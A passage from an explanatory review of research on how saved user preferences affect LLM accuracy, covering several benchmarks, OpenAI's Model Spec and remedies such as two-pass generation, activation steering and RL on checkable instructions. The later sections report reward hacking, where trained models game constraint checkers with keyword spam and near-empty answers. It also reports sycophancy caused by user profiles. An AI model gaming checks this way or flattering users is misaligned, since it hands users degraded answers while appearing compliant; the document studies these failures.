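*BenchPreS*, published in March 2026, measures how well models handle this last case. Each of its ten invented users has five saved preferences, such as a humorous tone, bold formatting or a nickname. The model drafts messages for 39 combinations of recipient and task. When it writes to a US tax official about a discrepancy, for example, it should use the bold formatting and leave out the humour. Three of the researchers independently labelled each preference as suitable or unsuitable, and the benchmark includes only those they all agreed on. It therefore tests clear cases, and models may do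 worse on borderline ones.

The benchmark reports two rates. The *misapplication rate* is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applies, and the *appropriate application rate* is the share of suitable preferences that it applies. A perfect model would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The table gives both rates for four models, first with the ordinary prompt and then with one that tells the model to use only the preferences that fit the task.

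| Model | Misapplication, ordinary → selective prompt | Appropriate application, ordinary → selective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% → 12.8% | 88.7% → 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% → 40.7% | 87.6% → 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% → 14.0% | 87.9% → 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% → 21.5% | 87.3% → 86.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. The researchers conclude that models that apply suitable preferences more often also consistently apply unsuitable ones more often. Across all ten models they tested, the two rates have a moderate correlation of 0.49 (calculated here from the published results), but it falls to 0.07 without Mistral 7B, which applied few preferences of either kind. The four models in the table applied suitable preferences about equally often, yet the rates at which they applied unsuitable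 ones differ by a factor of two. Turning on reasoning raised both rates in two model families, which is stronger evidence for a link.

The selective prompt cut Gemini's misapplication rate by 74 percentage points and its appropriate application rate by only four, so the two rates can change separately. Gemini could evidently distinguish most unsuitable preferences from suitable ones but didn't do so without the prompt. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that models often identify a preference as inapplicable and use it anyway. The prompt helped DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 much less, and GPT-5.2 went from the lowest misapplication rate of the four models to the third lowest.

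The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On average, only 1.7 of a user's five preferences suit a given message. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro would score about 87% and GPT-5.2 about 57% if a benchmark expected models to follow all five. If the benchmark instead counted correct decisions to apply a preference or leave it out, Gemini would score about 39% and GPT-5.2 about 69%.

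Misapplied preferences can also make a model worse at the task itself. Adding saved preferences lowered Gemini's average task-completion score from 4.86 to 3.75 out of 5, but hardly changed GPT-5.2's or DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's score held steady despite its 61% misapplication rate, so a message in an unsuitable style can still include everything it needs.

### When a preference bears on the question

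*BenchPreS* treats suitability as a yes-or-no matter. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, use three labels in their benchmark, RPEval:

- *Ignore*: the preference wouldn't improve the response and might mislead the model. A liking for the colour blue has no bearing on a reading list.
- *Support*: the preference could improve the response, but general advice would also do. A user who likes spicy food may welcome spicy options in a list of restaurants.
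- *Dominate*: the model must follow the preference. Recommending steak to a vegetarian is a serious error.

The researchers choose a label by asking whether using the preference would improve the response, whether the user would have had it in mind when asking, and whether it matches the focus of the question. For example, someone who likes Sichuan food might have that preference in mind when ordering dinner, but wouldn't when checking the weather.

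Asking what the user had in mind distinguishes between preferences that PERG treats alike. A user who types "keep it short" next to a question clearly has brevity in mind, but one who saved the same words a year ago may not. Many of PERG's preferences, such as wanting a practical example, would probably count as "Support" because following them can improve an explanation that would be acceptable anyway. Leaving out the example is then a smaller failure than recommending steak to a vegetarian.

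Models were poor at recognising preferences they should ignore. People labelled 86% of these correctly, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the prompt reminded the models to judge whether each preference applied. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four, did worst, which doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models do worse here. Having to choose among three options may account for some of the errors, because models did well in Jang and colleagues' tests when they only had to choose between applying a preference and suppressing it.

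When models wrote full responses for RPEval, they rarely ignored a preference that mattered. More often, they suggested only things that fit the preference, or added suggestions the user didn't need. Most of these tasks ask for recommendations, so the results don't show how often models ignore requests about how to present facts.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

A developer's published rules are another possible standard. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, mostly favours following the user. Under the October 2025 version, when the best answer won't fit a format the user has requested, such as a single word, the model should typically give the best answer that does fit. It should break the format only if every answer in that format would violate an instruction with more authority and the format offers no way to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a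 user demands a yes or no on whether a private person's phone number starts with 5. Either answer could reveal private information, so the model should say that it can't answer.

The paracetamol question is harder to settle this way. OpenAI assigns each instruction a level of authority, and its rule against factual errors has the same level as a user's own instructions, so authority alone doesn't decide between accuracy and a demand for "yes or no". Two other passages favour accuracy. In one, OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a confident wrong one. In the other, it says that personalization in products such as ChatGPT should never override principles above the lowest level of authority. The rule against factual errors is one level above the lowest, so accuracy comes first if "personalization" includes a user's saved preferences.

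OpenAI also says that a model that can't fulfil an instruction "should be explicit about this" and then follow the remaining ones. For example, if a user asks for a poem whose lines each have exactly 9 or 13 syllables, a model that is unsure of its count should tell the user to check it. OpenAI classes the same poem without that warning as a violation. But when a program will read the output, the model should return exactly what the developer requested, without comment. If the developer asked only for type labels to be added to some code, the model should leave a possible bug alone. In a chat with a person, it should mention the bug.

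These rules describe OpenAI's aims, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully meet them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the document. The document also changes, so an evaluator should state which version they used. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 revision that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

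### Silent and explained departures

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no to the paracetamol question and the model responds with two paragraphs about doses. The user can't tell whether the model overlooked the request or had a reason to set it aside. If the response instead begins, "I can't give you a reliable yes or no, because it depends on the dose," the user learns why a short answer would mislead. They can then supply the missing details, perhaps by asking about two 500 mg tablets for a healthy adult, and the model can answer in one word.

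Explaining a departure from the user's preference matters more when the departure is hard to see. Anyone can notice four unwanted paragraphs, but few readers will count the syllables in a poem.

Explaining why a preference was set aside also has drawbacks. The explanation adds words for a user who wanted fewer, and an unexpected sentence can stop a program from reading the output. If a model leaves a user's preferred jokes out of a letter to a tax office, a note about the omission would also be out of place in the letter, so it would have to go to the user separately. Listing several unsuitable preferences after every message would soon become tiresome.

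A model's explanation for setting a preference aside may not give the real reason. If the model writes more than the user asked for and explains that "it depends on the dose", the explanation is still useful because the user can check that claim about the medicine. The user can't check a claim about the model's motive, such as "I wrote more to protect you from a mistake", and it may be made up.

Users have a strong claim to decide whether a model should set their preference aside, since they know what the answer is for. A nurse who has already worked out a dose may want only a number to compare with their own. Models often misjudge which preferences matter, and a model that overrides requests whenever it detects a risk would be hard to rely on. OpenAI makes as many of its default rules as possible easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

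Users often state a preference without knowing what they will lose by it. Someone who saved "keep answers short" last year wasn't thinking of today's question about a child's medicine. Users who don't already know the answer also can't tell when a short one is misleading.

A model therefore has more reason to follow a preference when the user states it with the question and understands the risk, and more reason to set it aside when it is an old saved setting or the user can't see the danger. The model can use its judgment and still leave the user in control by setting the preference aside once, explaining why, and following it if the user repeats the request, unless every answer that follows it would be false. This is close to OpenAI's advice that a model may politely push back but should respect the user's final decision.

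### Scoring an explained departure

An evaluator who wants to excuse justified departures from a preference should decide which are justified before seeing any responses. Reviewers can assign each question-preference pair to one of the four cases. Where the conflict depends on the model's ability, a forced-compliance test can show whether following the preference makes that model less accurate. A grader then checks whether each response that sets a preference aside tells the user so and gives a reason that is true of the question.

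In this invented example, a model answered 1,000 questions correctly in the baseline run. With a preference stated, it gets 50 wrong and gives 100 correct answers that don't follow the preference. Those 100 divide as follows:

| | Explained to the user | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Departure justified** | 12 | 8 |
| **Departure not justified** | 5 | 75 |

PERG's rule counts all 100 as failures, which gives a robustness error of 15%. Excusing every justified departure lowers the error to 13%, and excusing only the justified departures that the model explained lowers it to 13.8%. The evaluator should also publish the four counts so that readers can apply a different rule. An explanation alone should not excuse a departure, because a model could then earn credit by adding a stock apology to each long answer.

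PERG's judge already gives a 2 to responses that acknowledge a preference but don't follow it, and a 1 to those that ignore it. Reporting the two scores separately would be an easy first step, although a 2 can also mean a weak attempt to comply.

A scoring rule that lets a model set a preference aside for good reason must also penalise a model that follows a preference it should have set aside. Otherwise, a model could answer "yes" to the paracetamol question and put jokes in every tax letter without losing a point. A misapplication rate like the one in *BenchPreS* counts the jokes as errors, and the correctness grade marks the "yes" wrong as long as the accepted answer is "it depends on the dose".

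## Remedies for each failure and their side effects

The most direct remedy for breakage is to hide the preference from the model until it has answered the question. In two-pass generation, one call answers the question and a second rewrites the answer to suit the user. Okite and colleagues built a version called Pref-Aligner and tested it on seven models. Breakage fell in six, but two of those six then ignored so many preferences that their total error rose.

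### Answering first and editing afterwards

Pref-Aligner uses the same model for both calls. The first prompt contains the question and a general instruction to be accurate. The second contains the question, the first answer, the preference and an instruction to adjust the answer "without re-answering the original query". If the preference is irrelevant, the model should return the answer unchanged. For a user who likes straightforward explanations, the second call might cut a long solution down to its final line. The model has already finished its reasoning by then, so a request for brevity can't shorten that reasoning.

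The table compares the ordinary single call with Pref-Aligner when the prompt contains one relevant preference. All figures are percentages of baseline-correct questions.

| Model | Breakage | Alignment failure | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 5.6 → 1.1 | 4.4 → 5.6 | 9.0 → 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.8 → 3.7 | 3.2 → 3.6 | 12.6 → 6.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 16.8 → 12.5 | 7.6 → 7.0 | 20.9 → 18.1 |
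| Mixtral-8x7B | 17.3 → 14.9 | 12.9 → 5.3 | 26.1 → 18.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 → 30.9 | 12.4 → 4.2 | 33.8 → 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 → 2.4 | 7.2 → 26.1 | 20.5 → 27.4 |
| Janus-7B | 21.9 → 5.2 | 19.5 → 87.4 | 34.6 → 88.9 |

Qwen3-8B almost stopped losing correct answers, but it ignored the preference more than three times as often. Its set-aside responses, calculated by subtraction, rose from 4.1% to 25.0%. About 84% of Janus's responses were correct but didn't follow the preference. Janus behaved almost like an editor that returns every answer unchanged, which would have no breakage but would fail every preference the first answer didn't already satisfy. Janus was trained to follow preferences while answering, which may not have prepared it to edit a finished answer.

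Mistral-7B had the opposite side effect. It followed the preference more often but lost more correct answers than with a single call. The preference itself probably wasn't the cause, because Mistral-7B also lost 30.9% of its correct answers when all five preferences in the prompt were irrelevant and the second call should have changed nothing. The other models' breakage rates were also nearly the same with relevant and irrelevant preferences. Most of the remaining breakage therefore seems to come from the second call itself. The model may answer the question again or drop the option letter while rewriting, and having to return the edit as JSON can also cause errors. An evaluator could measure this damage by running the second call with an instruction to change nothing.

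The abstract gives an average improvement of 25%, and the introduction gives both 20% and 25%. The main comparison covers only the first four models in the table, whose robustness error fell by an average of 29% (calculated). Across all seven models, the error rose by an average of 11%, mostly because of Janus. Without Janus, it fell by 14%. The effect of two-pass generation ranges from nearly halving the error to more than doubling it, so anyone considering it would need to test it on their own model.

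Two-pass generation also reduces how often preferences turn wrong answers into right ones. With a single call, Llama3-70B's gains offset most of its losses. With Pref-Aligner, it lost 1.1 correct answers and gained 0.5 for every 100 it had at baseline (calculated), so its net loss shrank only from 0.9 to 0.6. The second pass made its answers much more stable but hardly changed how many were right. Gemma-2-9B's net loss fell more, from 4.9 to 2.5.

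The remedy worked better on MATH, where the model has to write out a solution. Llama3-8B's breakage fell from 23.8% to 9.4% and its alignment failure from 46.6% to 7.6%. Nearly all the improvement in correctness came from a drop in responses that both ignored the preference and got the answer wrong. The share of responses that followed the preference but got the answer wrong fell only from 9.9% to 9.0%.

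### Reasoning before formatting

The same principle works for output formats. Lee and colleagues compared two remedies across 72 combinations of model, task and format. One used a second call to reformat a freely written answer. The other kept a single call but turned on thinking mode, so that the model reasoned before writing the structured answer.

| Remedy | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average gain in accuracy |
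|---|---|---|---|
| Second call | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 | 6.8 points |
| Thinking first | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 | 9.2 points |

Thinking was most reliable on mathematics, where it helped in 22 of 24 combinations and hurt in none. Eight of the 11 significant losses from thinking were on logic puzzles. Thinking also didn't remove Qwen3-32B's loss from writing in LaTeX, which in a single call was 6.8 points with thinking off and 8.4 with it on. Adding a second call with thinking off cut the loss to 0.5 points.

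A second call may improve scores partly for reasons other than separating reasoning from formatting. On science questions, Qwen3-8B scored about five points below its free-form result when it had to format its answer in one call, and about seven points above that result with two calls. Undoing the harm from formatting could only bring the score back to the free-form level, so the second call must also have corrected some answers or made them easier to score. An evaluator could separate these effects by adding a second call that rewrites the answer in plain text.

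A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer. That is a poor tradeoff for models whose performance drops little when they are asked for a specific format, as was true of the three newer closed models in this study.

Fan tried a cheaper version that needs only one call. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem freely and then write the result as JSON in the same response. The share of the loss that this recovers is:

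recovery = (delayed − simultaneous) / (ordinary − simultaneous)

On hard mathematics, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6% with an ordinary prompt and 37.4% when it reasoned inside the JSON. Formatting the answer after reasoning raised its score to 56.7%, recovering about 87% of the loss. The same change raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary prompt, recovering about 80% of the loss. But raising Haiku's token limit without changing the JSON prompt helped slightly more, so an evaluator should check the token limit before redesigning the prompt.

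GPT-4o scored 58.3% with delayed formatting, above its usual 53.0%, so the two-phase instructions may also have helped it reason. Delaying a tool call helps too. GPT-4o-mini did badly when it had to submit its answer through a tool immediately, but scored 59% when it could reason in one turn and call the tool in the next.

Turning on extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.7's JSON score on competition mathematics from 91.0% to 94.7%. The remaining 2.3-point gap from its ordinary score was too small to distinguish from chance on 133 problems.

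### Adjusting the model's internal state

A second call can keep a stated preference out of the first answer. This is harder to use when the preference comes from a long history of conversations, because some questions can't be answered without that history. The history can also bias the model's factual answers toward things the user said earlier. Sun and colleagues built PFQABench to test both situations, with 500 questions that depend on the user's history and 500 factual questions that shouldn't.

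Their remedy, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), changes the model's internal activations while it answers. The researchers first find the layer where adding the history most changes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They then train a probe on that layer, using factual questions that the history made the model get wrong and personal questions that the history made it get right. For each new question, the probe estimates the probability *p* that the history is interfering with the facts.

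The three variants use *p* differently:

- *Hard*: if *p* reaches a threshold, subtract the difference between the layer's state with the history and its state without it. This removes the history's effect on that layer.
- *Soft*: add γ(*p* − 0.5)*s* to the state, where γ sets the strength and *s* points from the average state for personal questions toward the average for factual ones. A high *p* pushes the model toward factual answering and a low *p* pushes it toward using the history.
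- *Mixed*: use the soft adjustment below the threshold and the hard one above it.

These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B when the system retrieves relevant parts of the user's history:

| Method | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.6% | 8.8% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 25.6% | 80.8% | 53.2% |
| Soft | 36.0% | 31.2% | 33.6% |
| Mixed | 34.8% | 80.4% | 57.6% |

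The hard variant restored factual accuracy but lowered the score on personal questions by ten points. The soft variant kept the personal score but improved factual accuracy much less. The mixed variant had the best average in all 12 combinations of model and personalization method, though on the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, it beat the hard variant by less than a point each time. The benchmark seems to concentrate on questions where the history misleads, since the factual score rises from 8.8% to 80% once the history's effect is removed. These scores are therefore not an estimate of how often the history misleads in ordinary use.

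The probe matters as much as the adjustment. When Sun and colleagues replaced the probe with random guesses, Llama's average with retrieved history fell from 57.6% to 31.0%. Replacing the steering direction with a random one lowered the average only to 52.4%.

The researchers also used small language models to simulate students, who asked a larger "teacher" model about facts they didn't know. Students whose teacher had access to a user's history ended up about 10.5% less accurate than those with an ordinary teacher. Mixed steering raised their accuracy by 7.0% on average. People may check answers more or less carefully than a small model does.

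Each PFQABench question tests either the facts or the use of history, so the benchmark can't show how steering affects a request like "keep it short", where the user wants an answer that is both correct and short. If the probe flagged the question, the hard variant would weaken the request along with everything else in the history, and a breakage error could become a set-aside response. An evaluator would need PERG's paired scores to detect that change. Steering also requires access to the model's internal state, so only the provider of a closed model could use it.

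### Prompts that exchange one failure for the other

Changing the prompt is cheaper than adding a second call or steering the model. Okite and colleagues tried three changes. They told the model to think step by step, gave it three worked examples of correct answers that followed a preference, or had it criticise and rewrite its first response. The results for Mistral-7B show how differently these affect the two failures:

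| Method | Breakage | Alignment failure | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.3% | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| Step by step | 17.6% | 15.9% | 29.1% |
| Worked examples | 20.9% | 33.8% | 45.7% |
| Self-critique | 18.7% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

The worked examples reduced breakage by more than five points, but alignment failure nearly tripled, and set-aside responses rose from 7.5% to 24.8%. An evaluator who measured only correctness would count the examples as a success. Each example demonstrated a preference of its own, so the model may have copied that style instead of the one this user wanted. Worked examples raised the robustness error of all five models that the researchers tested this way.

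Self-critique worked best for Mistral-7B. The overall figures include CommonsenseQA results with the probable scoring fault described earlier, but the improvement also appears on MMLU alone, where breakage fell from 27.3% to 19.0% and alignment failure stayed at 13.2%. Self-critique didn't help every model, as Llama3-8B's breakage on MMLU rose from 18.0% to 19.1%.

Wang and colleagues tested a related prompt in PRISK, their benchmark of the side effects of personalization. The prompt requires the model to reason, before answering, about whether it needs the user's profile and past conversations. The table shows the model's scores before and after the prompt was added, with its score without any user information in brackets. Higher scores are better.

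| Model | Avoids irrelevant personal details | Includes options useful to the user | Resists sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 → 100 (100) | 39.1 → 45.4 (86.5) | 20.3 → 48.0 (99.5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 91.0 (100) | 30.6 → 38.9 (83.0) | 0.4 → 42.5 (52.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 → 85.5 (100) | 46.9 → 53.1 (77.8) | 14.9 → 34.0 (99.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 (99.4) | 22.1 → 36.3 (71.3) | 0.4 → 21.0 (55.1) |

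Reflection stopped most of the needless mentions of the user's job, health or mood. It did much less to restore useful suggestions that the model had left out because of the profile. It only partly repaired sycophancy in most models, although Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten points of the score it got without user information. A model can easily delete a remark about someone's profession, but that doesn't undo the profile's influence on which options it considered.

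The experiment doesn't show whether reflection also made models drop information they should have used. Without that measure, a model that ignored every profile could look like a complete success in the first column.

### Getting a neglected preference followed

If a model overlooks a preference among irrelevant ones, filtering the list should help. Pref-Aligner does this in its second call, which has to pick out the relevant preference and apply it to a finished answer. When the list contained one relevant and five irrelevant preferences, Pref-Aligner cut alignment failure from 15.9% to 5.7% for Llama3-70B and from 35.2% to 5.3% for Mixtral. Both models benefited more than they did when given only the relevant preference.

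A filter can also remove a preference that matters. In BenchPreS, telling models to use only suitable preferences removed many unsuitable ones, along with a few suitable ones. Correcting a model's general bias toward applying preferences, as Jang and colleagues did, carries the same risk if the correction is too strong.

Moving the preference closer to the answer might help when the model forgets it during long reasoning. PERG doesn't test this, because Okite and colleagues always put the relevant preference third in the mixed list. Better evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who found that repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning improved compliance but lowered accuracy by six points. Anyone who adds a reminder should therefore count wrong answers as well as followed instructions.

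### Training on instructions that a program can check

Filters and reminders won't help much if the model's habits are too strong. Training might, since many models can already produce a compliant response but don't do so reliably. *VerIF* (2025) sampled 64 responses to each IFEval prompt from two models. The share of prompts with at least one fully compliant response was more than 20% higher than the share with a compliant response on a single try.

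Reinforcement learning can make those compliant responses more common. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program checks whether each one obeys the constraints, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) applied this to Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced IFBench. They trained the model on constraints from IFEval and 29 new ones, and kept the IFBench constraints for testing.

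| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general response quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

Compliance improved even on constraints the model hadn't practised, but response quality, as measured by AlpacaEval 2, fell by more than a third. Accuracy on mathematics and exam questions fell only slightly. Those questions had no preferences attached, so the results don't show whether the training changed the breakage rate.

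The cause is that a program that checks only the constraint gives the same reward to a wrong answer that follows the preference as to a full success. One sample prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and adds requirements about keywords and length. The trained model's output repeats the required keywords in bold over and over. *LIFT* (2026) measured a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-7B. During training on the 29 constraints that accompany IFBench, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. By the end, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the constraints. The alternative training data in *LIFT* avoided this, with median answers of 389 to 533 words, but those would be too long for users who want short answers.

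Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward for general quality. A response that met the constraints earned an extra point if a separate model rated it above a threshold, and lost half a point if it didn't. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, so the model kept most of its original quality, but the IFBench score dropped to 30, which erased about three quarters of the improvement on new constraints.

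Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, kept more of both without a separate rating model. Their method, CALIF, measures the probability the original model assigns to a response when given the request without the constraints. A string of keywords, for example, is an improbable answer to a question about flower prices. Rewarding high probability alone doesn't work, because models learn to repeat predictable phrases.

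CALIF therefore sets a range for each prompt. The original model's answer with the constraints gives the lower limit, and its answer without them gives the upper limit. A response inside the range gets the ordinary reward plus a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range gets only the ordinary reward, and one above it gets no reward. The table shows averages over five models or settings, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality.

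| Training | IFBench constraints met | Response quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept the original quality but only about 43% of the gain in compliance. It carried over better to other kinds of instruction than the constraint reward alone. On three benchmarks that grade with written criteria instead of programs, CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the constraint reward alone did so in 14.

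Current commercial models show signs of the same problem. Yoon and colleagues found that models with higher IFBench compliance tended to give lower-quality answers on the same prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality when it answered one request normally. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which IFBench counts as a success, but its quality score fell to 2.

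None of these quality scores directly measures correctness, since a judge may mark down an answer for being thin or awkward. For the failures in PERG, the natural reward would require an answer to be correct and to follow the preference. Okite and colleagues recommend training on both signals but haven't tested it. Such a reward would also need an exception for cases where the preference should be set aside, or the model would learn to force every answer into the requested form.

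### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy for the wrong cause can do harm without fixing anything. The first three rows below list faults in the evaluation or its settings, so fixing them doesn't require changing the model.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What to watch for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change as often with a placebo prompt | Repeat the runs and report only the difference from the placebo | Whether there are enough questions to detect a real loss |
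| The answer is right but the program can't read it | Fix the answer extraction or use a separate grader | Wrong answers that the new grader accepts |
| The response runs out of tokens | Raise the limit | Cost and waiting time |
| The preference cuts the reasoning short | Let the model think before it answers | Accuracy on each kind of task, and rules about exact form |
| The model solves and formats at the same time | Use a second call or delayed formatting | Alignment failure, and answers lost when the second call should change nothing |
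| The user's history distorts facts | Withhold the history or steer the model's internal state | Questions that need the history, and preferences stored in it |
| Irrelevant preferences crowd out the relevant one | Filter the list or apply preferences in a separate call | Suitable preferences that the model no longer applies |
| The model forgets the preference during long reasoning | Repeat it just before the answer | Breakage rate |
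| Habit overrides the preference | Train on checkable instructions, with a reward for answering well | Response quality, answer length and breakage rate |
| Following the preference would make the answer wrong | Provide private space to reason, or set the preference aside and explain why | Departures that were not justified |
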